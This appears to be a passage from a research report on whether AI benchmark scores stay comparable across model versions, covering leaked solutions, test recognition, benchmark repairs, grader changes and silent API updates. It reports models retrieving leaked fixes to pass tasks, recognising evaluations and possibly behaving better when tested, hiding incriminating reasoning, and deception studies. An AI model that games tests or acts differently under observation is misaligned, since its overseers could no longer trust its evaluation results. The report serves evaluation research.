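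| Version, at maximum effort | Sources open | Sources sealed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

Opus's score rose 14.8 points over two updates with the sources open but only 6.0 with them sealed, so access to the sources accounts for about 60% of the apparent progress. Sealing them cut the gain between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 from 6.4 points to 1.6, and two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by 1.6 points. Sealing hardly affected the comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at their highest effort. GPT-5.5 scored 1.2 points lower than GPT-5.4 with the sources open and 0.8 points lower with them sealed.

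The number of lookups is a poor guide to how many points they add. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max passed about 55% of the tasks with a fix it had retrieved, but its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the sources. It could evidently solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The lower score may also somewhat understate how well the model would do in ordinary programming, where people can read documentation and a project's history. The difference between the two scores also depends on the instructions, because telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the fix.

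Comparing the same tasks with sources open and sealed, as Cursor did, works better than comparing tasks where a leak occurred with tasks where none did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the second kind of comparison on six medical tests in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On an older test, MedMCQA, their main agent's searches found the answers to about a quarter of the questions, and the agent nearly always got those right. They conclude that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

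That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where its searches returned no suspicious sites (20.8%). But the 77 may have been harder or easier than the rest. On MedMCQA, the same subtraction gives −2.9 points, which would mean that leaks lowered the score. The agent also found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most 2 points.

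### Correcting for familiarity

An evaluator can make a similar correction for other kinds of familiarity by testing both versions on two forms, one public and one hidden. Suppose the scores are:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed form | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| Matched hidden form | 64 | 67 | 3 |

Familiarity can't have helped on the hidden form, so the 3-point gain there estimates the real improvement. Under the correction, the other 5 points come from familiarity.

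The two forms don't have to be equally hard. The old version's 6-point gap between them may exist only because the hidden form is harder, and that difference cancels out in the correction. But if the forms are equally hard, the old version was already familiar with the exposed one, and familiarity would have added 6 points to its score and 11 to the new version's. The correction estimates how much the benefit of familiarity grew between versions, but doesn't measure how large it was in the old version.

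The calculation assumes that a real improvement raises both scores equally. This fails near the top of a scale, where the score on one form has little room to rise, and it may fail when the forms contain different kinds of items. In the ImageNet retest, each one-point gain on the old photographs came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. If a real improvement raised the hidden score 1.5 times as much as the exposed score, the 3-point gain on the hidden form would correspond to 2 points on the exposed form, and familiarity would account for 6 of the 8 points gained there.

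The hidden form also has to be truly unfamiliar. If a share *c* of the familiarity benefit carries over to it, then

Familiarity = (gain on exposed form − gain on hidden form) ÷ (1 − c)

| Share carried over | Familiarity (points) | Real change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| 25% | 6.7 | +1.3 |
| 50% | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 76% | 20.8 | −12.8 |

The last row uses Opoku and Banahene's estimate for paraphrases, and its result is hardly believable. Dividing by 0.24 makes any error in the 5 points about four times as large, and the 76% is also very uncertain. This correction therefore doesn't work when the hidden form is made of reworded public items.

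Even with a good hidden form, the estimate is noisy because it combines four scores. Suppose each form has 500 items and 15% of the answers change between versions. The 5-point estimate then has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.7. If the hidden form had only 100 items, the interval would run from −3.3 to 13.3, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether familiarity had contributed anything.

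A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) applies the correction to a model known to have seen the test questions. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 200 public science questions until it answered them all correctly. Its score on those questions rose from 62.5% to 100%, and its score on 100 fresh questions rose from 53% to 74%. Under the correction, about 16 of the 37.5 points gained on the public questions count as memorization. The other 21 count as real improvement because the model gained as much on the fresh questions, although some of that gain could come from learning the format.

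The leak also reversed a ranking. On the public questions the small model beat GPT-4o mini, which scored 84.5%, but on the fresh ones GPT-4o mini led 81% to 74%.

### How often models recognize a test

Researchers usually measure test recognition by reading a model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions that it may be in a test.

By this measure, recognition has increased in several recent versions. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. According to Forkast, OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, called "metagaming", more often than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in its list of results, *Scheming research*, that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had observed by May 2026.

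These companies train their models in private, so outsiders can't see where the increase comes from. The developer of OLMo 3, however, publishes checkpoints from throughout training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often the reasoning at each stage mentioned a test, using 444 safety prompts with eight answers to each. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining and much higher during fine-tuning on example answers. It fell sharply after training on preferences between pairs of answers, then rose by about half during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 differs from OLMo 3 only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, yet its rate was roughly twice as high.

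The models probably picked up some of this habit from their training data. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the example answers, and 21% of its answers to one set of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The later fall is harder to explain, because the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%), which should have pushed the rate up.

Some of the remarks the measure counts are also guesses that a user is testing the AI's boundaries. A model may produce the same remarks when it suspects a real user of trying to trick it, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

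The rate can also be low. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. That study examined how user preferences influence answers, and its tasks may have looked less like safety tests.

Comparing versions by how often their written reasoning mentions tests could become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a new version mentions tests less often, it may recognize fewer of them, or it may write down less of what it recognizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to study the second possibility. Researchers trained a model to add type hints, optional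 labels in Python code, only when it believes it is in an evaluation. The hints can then appear even when its reasoning doesn't mention a test.

### Whether recognition changes safety scores

Researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that open models mentioned a test in about 3 to 6% of their answers on safety tests, and refused 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others. Even if recognizing the test caused the whole difference, it would have raised the total refusal rate by only about 0.1 to 1.1 points. If a new version mentioned tests in 6% of its answers instead of 3%, its refusal rate would rise by at most about half a point as a result. That could matter when the difference between versions is 1.4 points, but it is far less than 18 points. The effect could be larger if models also recognize tests without mentioning them.

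The difference may not be causal, because some prompts both look like tests and are easy to refuse. In Apollo Research's original analysis, GPT-5 acted deceptively less often when it mentioned that it was being tested, which suggested that it was behaving well for the evaluators. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* withdraws that interpretation. In the new analysis, GPT-5 recognized an alignment test in 14.4% of all samples but only 7.2% of the deceptive ones. This difference arose because some of the 24 test environments produced more recognition and less deception than others. Within most environments, recognition and deception were unrelated. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to act deceptively when it recognized the test, perhaps because it first reasoned at greater length about the ethical conflict.

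The OLMo analysis avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. It used prompts from the Fortress safety test and compared refusals between answers that mentioned a test and answers that didn't. The difference varied widely from checkpoint to checkpoint. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

Editing a model's reasoning gives better evidence about cause. Researchers insert or remove a remark about being tested, let the model continue, and see whether its behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks increased refusals by Kimi K2.5 on Fortress, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the remarks reduced covert actions.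 The effect may well depend on the model and the task, so an evaluator can't assume that one model is unaffected just because another model is.

Other researchers intervene on a model's internal activity instead. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes using this approach to make open models more or less aware of tests, and the effect on safety behavior varied in size and direction between models. A talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses Anthropic's version of the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing some features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, which moved it closer to the older Sonnet 4 on both measures. Some of the apparent improvement between those versions could therefore come from better test recognition. But suppressing a feature may also impair a model's judgment about suspicious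 requests in general, which would increase misbehavior for a different reason.

According to an Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside evaluator Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of one model. But the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

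Models can also learn to score as safer on safety tests without mentioning a test in their reasoning. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found this after training models on invented documents about how evaluations work. These models are perhaps the closest match to a person who has learned how a kind of test works, and new questions of the same kind would not remove their advantage.

A more useful check is to give both versions matched prompts that look more and less like a test. Suppose the share of safe answers rises from 96% in the old version to 98% in the new one on the test-like prompts, but falls from 95% to 94% on the realistic ones. The new version would seem safer if only the test-like prompts were used. Kaplan made a related comparison among the questions used to track his altered models. Those that looked most like test questions showed no less drift than the others, which suggests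 that the models had not hidden the change by recognizing the test. But all of his questions looked somewhat like a test, so he could not rule out this possibility.

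## Keeping scores comparable when the test itself changes

New questions keep familiarity from raising a score, but they also make the score hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose the old version of a model scored 60 on last year's form of a test, and the new version scores 75 on this year's. The 15-point rise could come from a better model or from easier questions. To separate the two, the evaluator gives the old version this year's form, and it scores 72. The new version is therefore only 3 points better on the same questions, and the other 12 points come from the change of form.

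Schools have long had this problem. Kolen (1988) explains that a student who takes an easier form of a test has an unfair advantage over one who takes a harder form, so testing programs adjust the scores. Putting scores from two forms on one scale is called *linking*.

### How test makers link two forms

The most direct method is to give both forms to the same people. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the standard linear conversion:

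Converted score = mean on new form + (SD on new form ÷ SD on old form) × (old score − mean on old form)

A score one standard deviation above average on the old form becomes a score one standard deviation above average on the new form.

The order of the forms can affect people's scores, but not a language model's. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out another advantage: every model can answer every item. That is rarely feasible with people.

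If the provider has withdrawn the old version, the evaluator can't give it the new form but can use *anchor items*, which appear on both forms. Suppose the old version got 60% right on both the anchors and the rest of the old form, and the new version gets 63% on the anchors and 75% on the rest of the new form. The new version gained only 3 points on the anchors, so the new items must be about 12 points easier than the old ones.

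Anchors give a noisier estimate of the gain than rerunning the old version on the new form. With 100 anchors, and 15% of answers changing between versions, the gain has a standard error of 3.9 points. If the old version could take all 500 items of the new form, the standard error would be 1.7 points. Anchors are also the only items on the new form that have been used before. If the new version saw them in training, the link will overstate its improvement, so evaluators need to keep them secret.

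Moses lists strict conditions for treating scores from two forms of a test as interchangeable. Both forms must measure the same thing under the same conditions, with equally high reliability, and the conversion between their scores must be the same whichever group of test takers it is based on. Moses calls these conditions aspirational even for school tests.

### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has changed several times in 2026. Form 2.1, released in May, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in form 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instructions and grading tests disagreed in 16 tasks, 12 tasks relied on outside software or web pages that had since changed, and 8 allowed too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

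The 12 tasks broken by outside changes are especially risky when comparing model versions, because the test changed without anyone editing it. If a software package changes between two evaluations, the later model can fail a task that its predecessor passed, even if it is no less capable.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists results for 14 pairs of model and harness on both versions of the test. The average score rose from 57.8% to 62.5%, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 12.1. Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained the most, although neither the model nor the harness had changed.

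With these bridging runs, anyone can convert a 2.0 score to the 2.1 scale. The standard deviations were 10.3 and 11.2 points, so a score of 70% on the old form becomes about 76%. For a single pair, though, the converted score typically misses the real one by about 4 points. That is accurate enough to place an old agent roughly on the new leaderboard. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both forms and found that the rankings correlated at 0.958, with no agent moving more than three places. But 4 points is more than the usual difference between successive versions, as a comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 shows:

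| | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on form 2.0 | 58.0% | 62.9% |
| Opus 4.6 on form 2.1 | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Opus 4.7 on form 2.1 | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Apparent gain, ignoring the change of form | +10.9 | +3.2 |
| Gain after converting the old score | +6.1 | −2.0 |
| Gain on form 2.1 alone | −1.2 | +2.3 |

*The first three rows are Snorkel AI's figures. The gains follow from them and are in points.*

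The conversion gets the direction wrong in both harnesses. The last row is the fair comparison if the settings matched, and both of its differences are small enough to be noise.

One reason for the errors is that the new form did not make the test easier by the same amount for every agent. The seven pairs that used the model developer's own harness gained an average of 7.1 points, while the same seven models gained only 2.5 with Terminus 2, a harness that works with any model. This breaks Moses's condition that the conversion should be the same for every group. The gain also depended on ability, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the weakest agents seldom solve a hard task even when it works properly.

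### Faulty items and false signs of change

A faulty item can hide a real improvement. Agents passed the task polyglot-c-py 5% of the time on form 2.0, and 80% of the time after the maintainers corrected its grading tests. A new model version that had learned to solve this task would have gained almost nothing on the old form. Five such tasks, where the old tests often rejected valid solutions, account for about 3.4 points of the average rise in the total score.

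Other faults cause wrong answers to be marked correct. In a task called overfull-hbox, a broken setup left the grading tests with no correct result to compare against, and they passed outputs that the repaired tests reject. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. An evaluator who compared an old version's result before the repair with a new version's result after it would see an apparent decline caused by the repair.

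OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that such faults are common. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the test). In a separate review, with five software engineers per task, the engineers found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

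Three of the four main kinds of fault that OpenAI found can make a good solution fail. Some grading tests require details that aren't in the instructions, some instructions leave out requirements that a programmer could not guess, and some instructions point the model toward the wrong behavior. If these faults made 30% of tasks impossible, a real improvement from 70% to 80% on the sound tasks would raise the total score only from 49% to 56%.

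The fourth kind is a grading test that checks too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this in 9.4% of the tasks. A new version that left more fixes incomplete could still keep its score on these tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are weak evidence of its skill.

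An unstated requirement in a test can also raise or lower a model's score when its skill has not changed. If an update changes how the model names its functions, the model may start or stop passing tests that require a particular name.

An evaluator who has kept the results for each task can drop the faulty tasks and recompute both model versions' scores without running anything again. Buchanan and colleagues prefer to repair faulty tasks, because dropping them narrows what the benchmark covers. When a task's instructions and tests disagreed, the company Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to match the tests, which gives away part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. The two repaired benchmarks may therefore differ in difficulty, even though both started from the same 89 tasks.

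### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 was a harder test with 74 tasks. Version 4.0 fixed 19 of them and removed 8. According to Terminal-Bench, two of the removed tasks were saturated: every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Models refused two others, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Removing saturated tasks lowers scores without any change in the models. A model that solved 25 of the 74 tasks, including the two saturated ones, would drop from 33.8% to 31.9%. Those tasks no longer help rank the best models, but they are useful for detecting a decline, since a new version that fails one has probably lost some ability. Removing tasks because models refuse them also makes it harder to notice when an update changes how often a model refuses.

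The maintainers also adjusted the memory and processing power for each task and set an eight-hour time limit for every task, so that the best models rarely run out of time. This reduces noise but also removes most of the effect of speed on scores. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on form 2.1 with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus 2, and that most of this gap disappeared when both had 32 times as long.

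Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 at 42.7% on form 3.0 and Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on form 4.0. A reader would need Opus 5's score on form 4.0 to know how much of that 22-point rise came from the model.

Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases by what evaluators must redo to keep scores comparable. A change to the tasks or their resources raises the first number, and evaluators must rerun the agents. A change to the grading alone raises the second number, and evaluators only regrade saved results. Under this rule, release 2.1 would have been 3.0, because it changed instructions and memory limits. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that only the affected tasks need rerunning or regrading, which makes frequent repairs practical.

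### Item response theory

The linear conversion works on total scores. *Item response theory* (IRT) instead estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test taker on a single scale. In a common form of the theory,

Probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if the item's difficulty equals the model's ability, 73% if the item is one unit easier, and 27% if it is one unit harder.

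The scale has no natural zero. Adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same, so separate analyses of two forms can give numbers that don't match. Anchor items solve this. If their average difficulty is 0.5 in the old analysis and 0.1 in the new one, adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty in the new analysis puts both on the same scale, provided the units are the same size.

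In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues apply this to collections of language-model tests that grow over time. They keep the anchors' values fixed when they add a new dataset, so nobody has to retest the earlier models. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points on average. Such a prediction can place a model among hundreds of others, but it is too rough to show whether a 1.4-point difference between versions is real. The method also needs results from dozens of other models (about 100 for one of the two collections). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that items chosen from existing models' answers may not distinguish newer models as well.

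*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). A shared scale makes it possible to follow progress over years in which every individual test became too easy.

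Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions and found that the faster estimation methods can give unreliable rankings and item values when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed. This problem probably applies to a developer's private safety test, which perhaps only a handful of models have taken. Safety may also need more than one scale. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses three separate abilities to describe models' results on a set of safety benchmarks. If the old version of the model is still available, running it on the new form of the test is simpler and requires none of these assumptions.

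### Items that are harder for some models than for others

Anchors work only if they keep the same relative difficulty for every model. Suppose an update raises a model's coding score by 10 points and leaves its law score unchanged. Its score on the anchors will rise by 8 points if four-fifths of them test coding and the rest test law, but by only 2 points if one-fifth test coding. The estimated difficulty of the new items will be off by a corresponding amount.

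Models from different developers differ in this way. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much the choice of test items affects close comparisons. They identified items that were unusually easy or hard for one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, given the models' general abilities. They then rescored the models on the half of the items where families differed least. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47% of pairs from different families that had been within 1 point of each other swapped places, compared with 11 to 25% when the half was chosen at random. On the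 fifth benchmark, the selected half produced no more reversals than random halves did.

On the same four benchmarks, close pairs within a family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. Comparing successive versions of one model therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. A successor with new pretraining may differ from its predecessor as much as a model from another family does.

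Researchers try to protect the link by choosing anchors carefully. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated tests using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks are steadiest across languages, then checks every other item for a shift. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) drops anchors with unstable estimates and gives more weight to anchors with more answers. But removing every anchor that shifts may discard evidence of real change between two model versions, because an item may suddenly become easier or harder when the model itself has changed.

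### Reworded items as a second form

Rewording the old questions is an easy but weak way to make a second form. A model that has memorized the answers keeps much of its advantage, as the experiments with leaked questions showed. Rewording also doesn't broaden the test, since 500 paraphrases in the invented safety test would still cover the same 500 requests. If the developer chose the new model version partly because it happened to do well on those requests, it will probably do well on the paraphrases too.

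Paraphrases can also be harder than the originals, perhaps more so for one model version than for the other. They are more useful for checking whether a result depends on the exact wording, which requires testing both model versions on both wordings.

### A new grader or rubric

Replacing the grader changes the form of a test even if every prompt stays the same. In the safety example, suppose the old version's 96.0% came from one grader and the new version's 94.6% from its replacement. The evaluator can have the new grader score the old version's stored answers. If those answers score 94.8%, the fall shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.2.

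Rescoring requires the old answers but not the old grader, which may no longer exist. Partway through the study in *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a provider retired one of the 12 AI graders. The study also compared five pairs of older and newer graders on student essays. In every pair, the newer grader was significantly stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring 20 essays with both graders was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

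Adding or subtracting a fixed amount does not always make scores comparable. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three AI graders of research proposals with their successors. The newer Qwen grader was mainly more lenient, and a conversion can correct for that on average. But if a new grader ranks the answers differently, no conversion of the old totals can recover the new order, so the evaluator has to rescore every answer. The newer Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so rescoring with it would make two versions look equal whether or not they were. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a grader, and suggest running about 200 trial gradings to check for this problem before a grader scores anything important.

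Rewording the grader's instructions can have similar effects. Switching to an equivalent prompt made the newer Mistral grader's scores vary more but did not affect its predecessor's. In Sunkavalli's study, the graders' order of strictness changed only slightly on Portuguese essays when the rubric was reworded (a rank correlation of 0.89), but changed much more on English ones (0.56).

*Who Drifted* (2026) grades the same responses repeatedly to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the grader or the system under test. In its test of stricter grading instructions on 1,498 responses, a content filter stopped the grader from scoring three. A filter could block far more on a safety test full of harmful requests. In that case, the evaluator should compare the two versions only on prompts where the grader scored both answers.

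Some leaderboards don't rescore models. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, permanently ties each model's score to the panel of graders that produced it and treats scores as comparable only within one panel. This avoids false comparisons, but comparing models scored by different panels still requires grading their answers again.

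## Changes observed in deployed models

Kaplan and the other researchers who altered models knew what they had changed, but people who watch a deployed model usually have only its answers. When those answers look different, they have to work out whether anything really changed and, if so, why.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The first widely discussed case came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these versions side by side under separate names. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

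All 500 numbers in that test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the pattern reversed, with the March version doing badly and the June version doing well. Each composite was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not tell it was composite from its last digit.

Chen and colleagues revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, with the composites drawn at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. On this test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the later one. That drop is about 17 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. But the breakdown of the results suggests that the March version already had little ability to tell primes from composites.

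| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

*The row for composites follows from the other two, assuming that the results on primes stayed the same.*

The June version called almost every number composite and so got half of them right. The March version did much better, but many of the composites were easy to identify, since about two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version.

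Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and judged its reasoning mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model listed the possible factors and then simply asserted that none of them divided the number. One published answer supports their objection. It gives 4,323 ÷ 3 as 1,441 with a remainder, but 3 divides 4,323 exactly.

The revision also offers a better explanation of the drop. The prompt told the models to think step by step. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version ignored the instruction and wrote about four. In a second task, the models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction to reason in steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without it, accuracy was 27.0% in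 March and 32.0% in June. The June version was therefore no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out the steps that had raised the March version's score. Testing whether it could still do so would have required another way to get the steps in writing, such as asking for one per message.

The coding test had a similar flaw. In June, only 10% of GPT-4's programs ran as delivered, down from 52% in March. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer version had added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. When the code was checked in the revision, with the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The test had only 50 problems, so the improvement is uncertain, but the results show no sign of a decline. The formatting change was still a problem for anyone whose software ran the model's output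 directly.

The June version of GPT-4 looked safer. It directly answered 5 of 100 questions that a model should decline, down from 21. With a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the number fell from 78 to 31. GPT-3.5 answered 8 of the questions without the jailbreak, up from 2, which Chen and colleagues interpreted as the model becoming less conservative. If the two sets of answers were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

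"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" also reports a direct measurement of noise for one task, an opinion survey. Two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the opinions changed between the two versions. Repeated runs like these support a claim of real change much better than a single run of each version does.

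### Hourly checks of model APIs

The two GPT-4 versions had different names, so anyone could compare them. An unannounced change is harder to detect, because someone has to be testing the model both before and after it happens. Repeating ordinary tests often enough to catch such changes is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project called DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day for $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

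Their own method, which could detect tiny alterations from a model's response to the single letter "x", costs about 14 cents a year per model. In 2025 they used it to check 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model) every hour for more than four months.

Each hour, their program sent the letter and asked for one token. It recorded the endpoint's reported probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the program averaged 24 readings and compared the result with the average of the previous 24. It flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. To meet the second condition, a typical token had to become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

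The program flagged 37 changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints had a combined 6.9 years of observation. With so little data, the true rate at OpenAI could be as high as about 0.4 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose parameters are public, partly because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models.

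None of this shows whether a flagged model had become less safe or less capable. New parameters change the probabilities, but new chips or software can too. In one case only the text attached to the probabilities changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it split words into tokens. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

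The program can also miss changes that matter. If a provider makes a model's answers shorter, for example, the first token may stay the same. In the laboratory the method detected a single step of extra training, but the monitoring program used a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so it could have missed small updates. The method also needs an endpoint that reports probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. It is best used as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, as a cheap way to decide when to run a proper test.

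### One name, several models

Many changes are silent because a provider's name for a model does not identify exactly what the user is getting. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release. One name they traced, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", referred to ten successive releases over 19 months.

| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
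|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Publishes safety test results with numbers | 7 |
| Publishes which exact version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while its API offers a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Even if it did, some doubt would remain, because the provider could change the standing instructions or a safety filter without changing the version's name. Eight of the nine developers publish release notes, but at most four use them to describe changes in how an existing version behaves.

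Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results show how easily a change could go unannounced but not how often that happens. One person did the scoring, and a second checked the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall also found that the hosting company Replicate at least partly solves the problem by labeling each deployment with a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator who recorded the code can later confirm that the same files are in use. Another obstacle is that six of the nine developers have legal terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it.

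*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much behavior can change under one model name. It tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. One AI model played the user for 20 turns, and another counted harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. In mid-August 2025, when the SpiralBench benchmark ran the same 14 opening prompts on "gpt-5-chat-latest", the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones. When the study repeated the test in early October, helpful behaviors outnumbered harmful ones by a similar factor.

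Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance. A change in the simulated user or the grader is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o's results hardly changed between August and October. A change in the model is less surprising because OpenAI offers "gpt-5-chat-latest" so that developers can test whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The reversal is a good reason not to treat test results for such a name as lasting evidence. It doesn't support the paper's broader claim that safety testing is practically for naught because models can change the next day. A dated version should be more stable, and GPT-4o's results stayed much the same even under a "latest" name.

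Kirgis and colleagues also compared the API with the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. Although both were supposed to provide the same model, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Someone who monitors only the API could therefore miss a change that affects ordinary users, or report one that doesn't reach them.

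### Blaming a silent update

Results under a fixed model name can change by chance, even if the provider has changed nothing. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, which they say suggests a silent change in infrastructure. Ordinary randomness could easily produce the same result. If a prompt passes 90% of the time, it has about a one-in-five chance of passing all three runs on one day and failing at least one of three on the next. With 25 prompts, some reversals like this are likely even without a change to the model or infrastructure.

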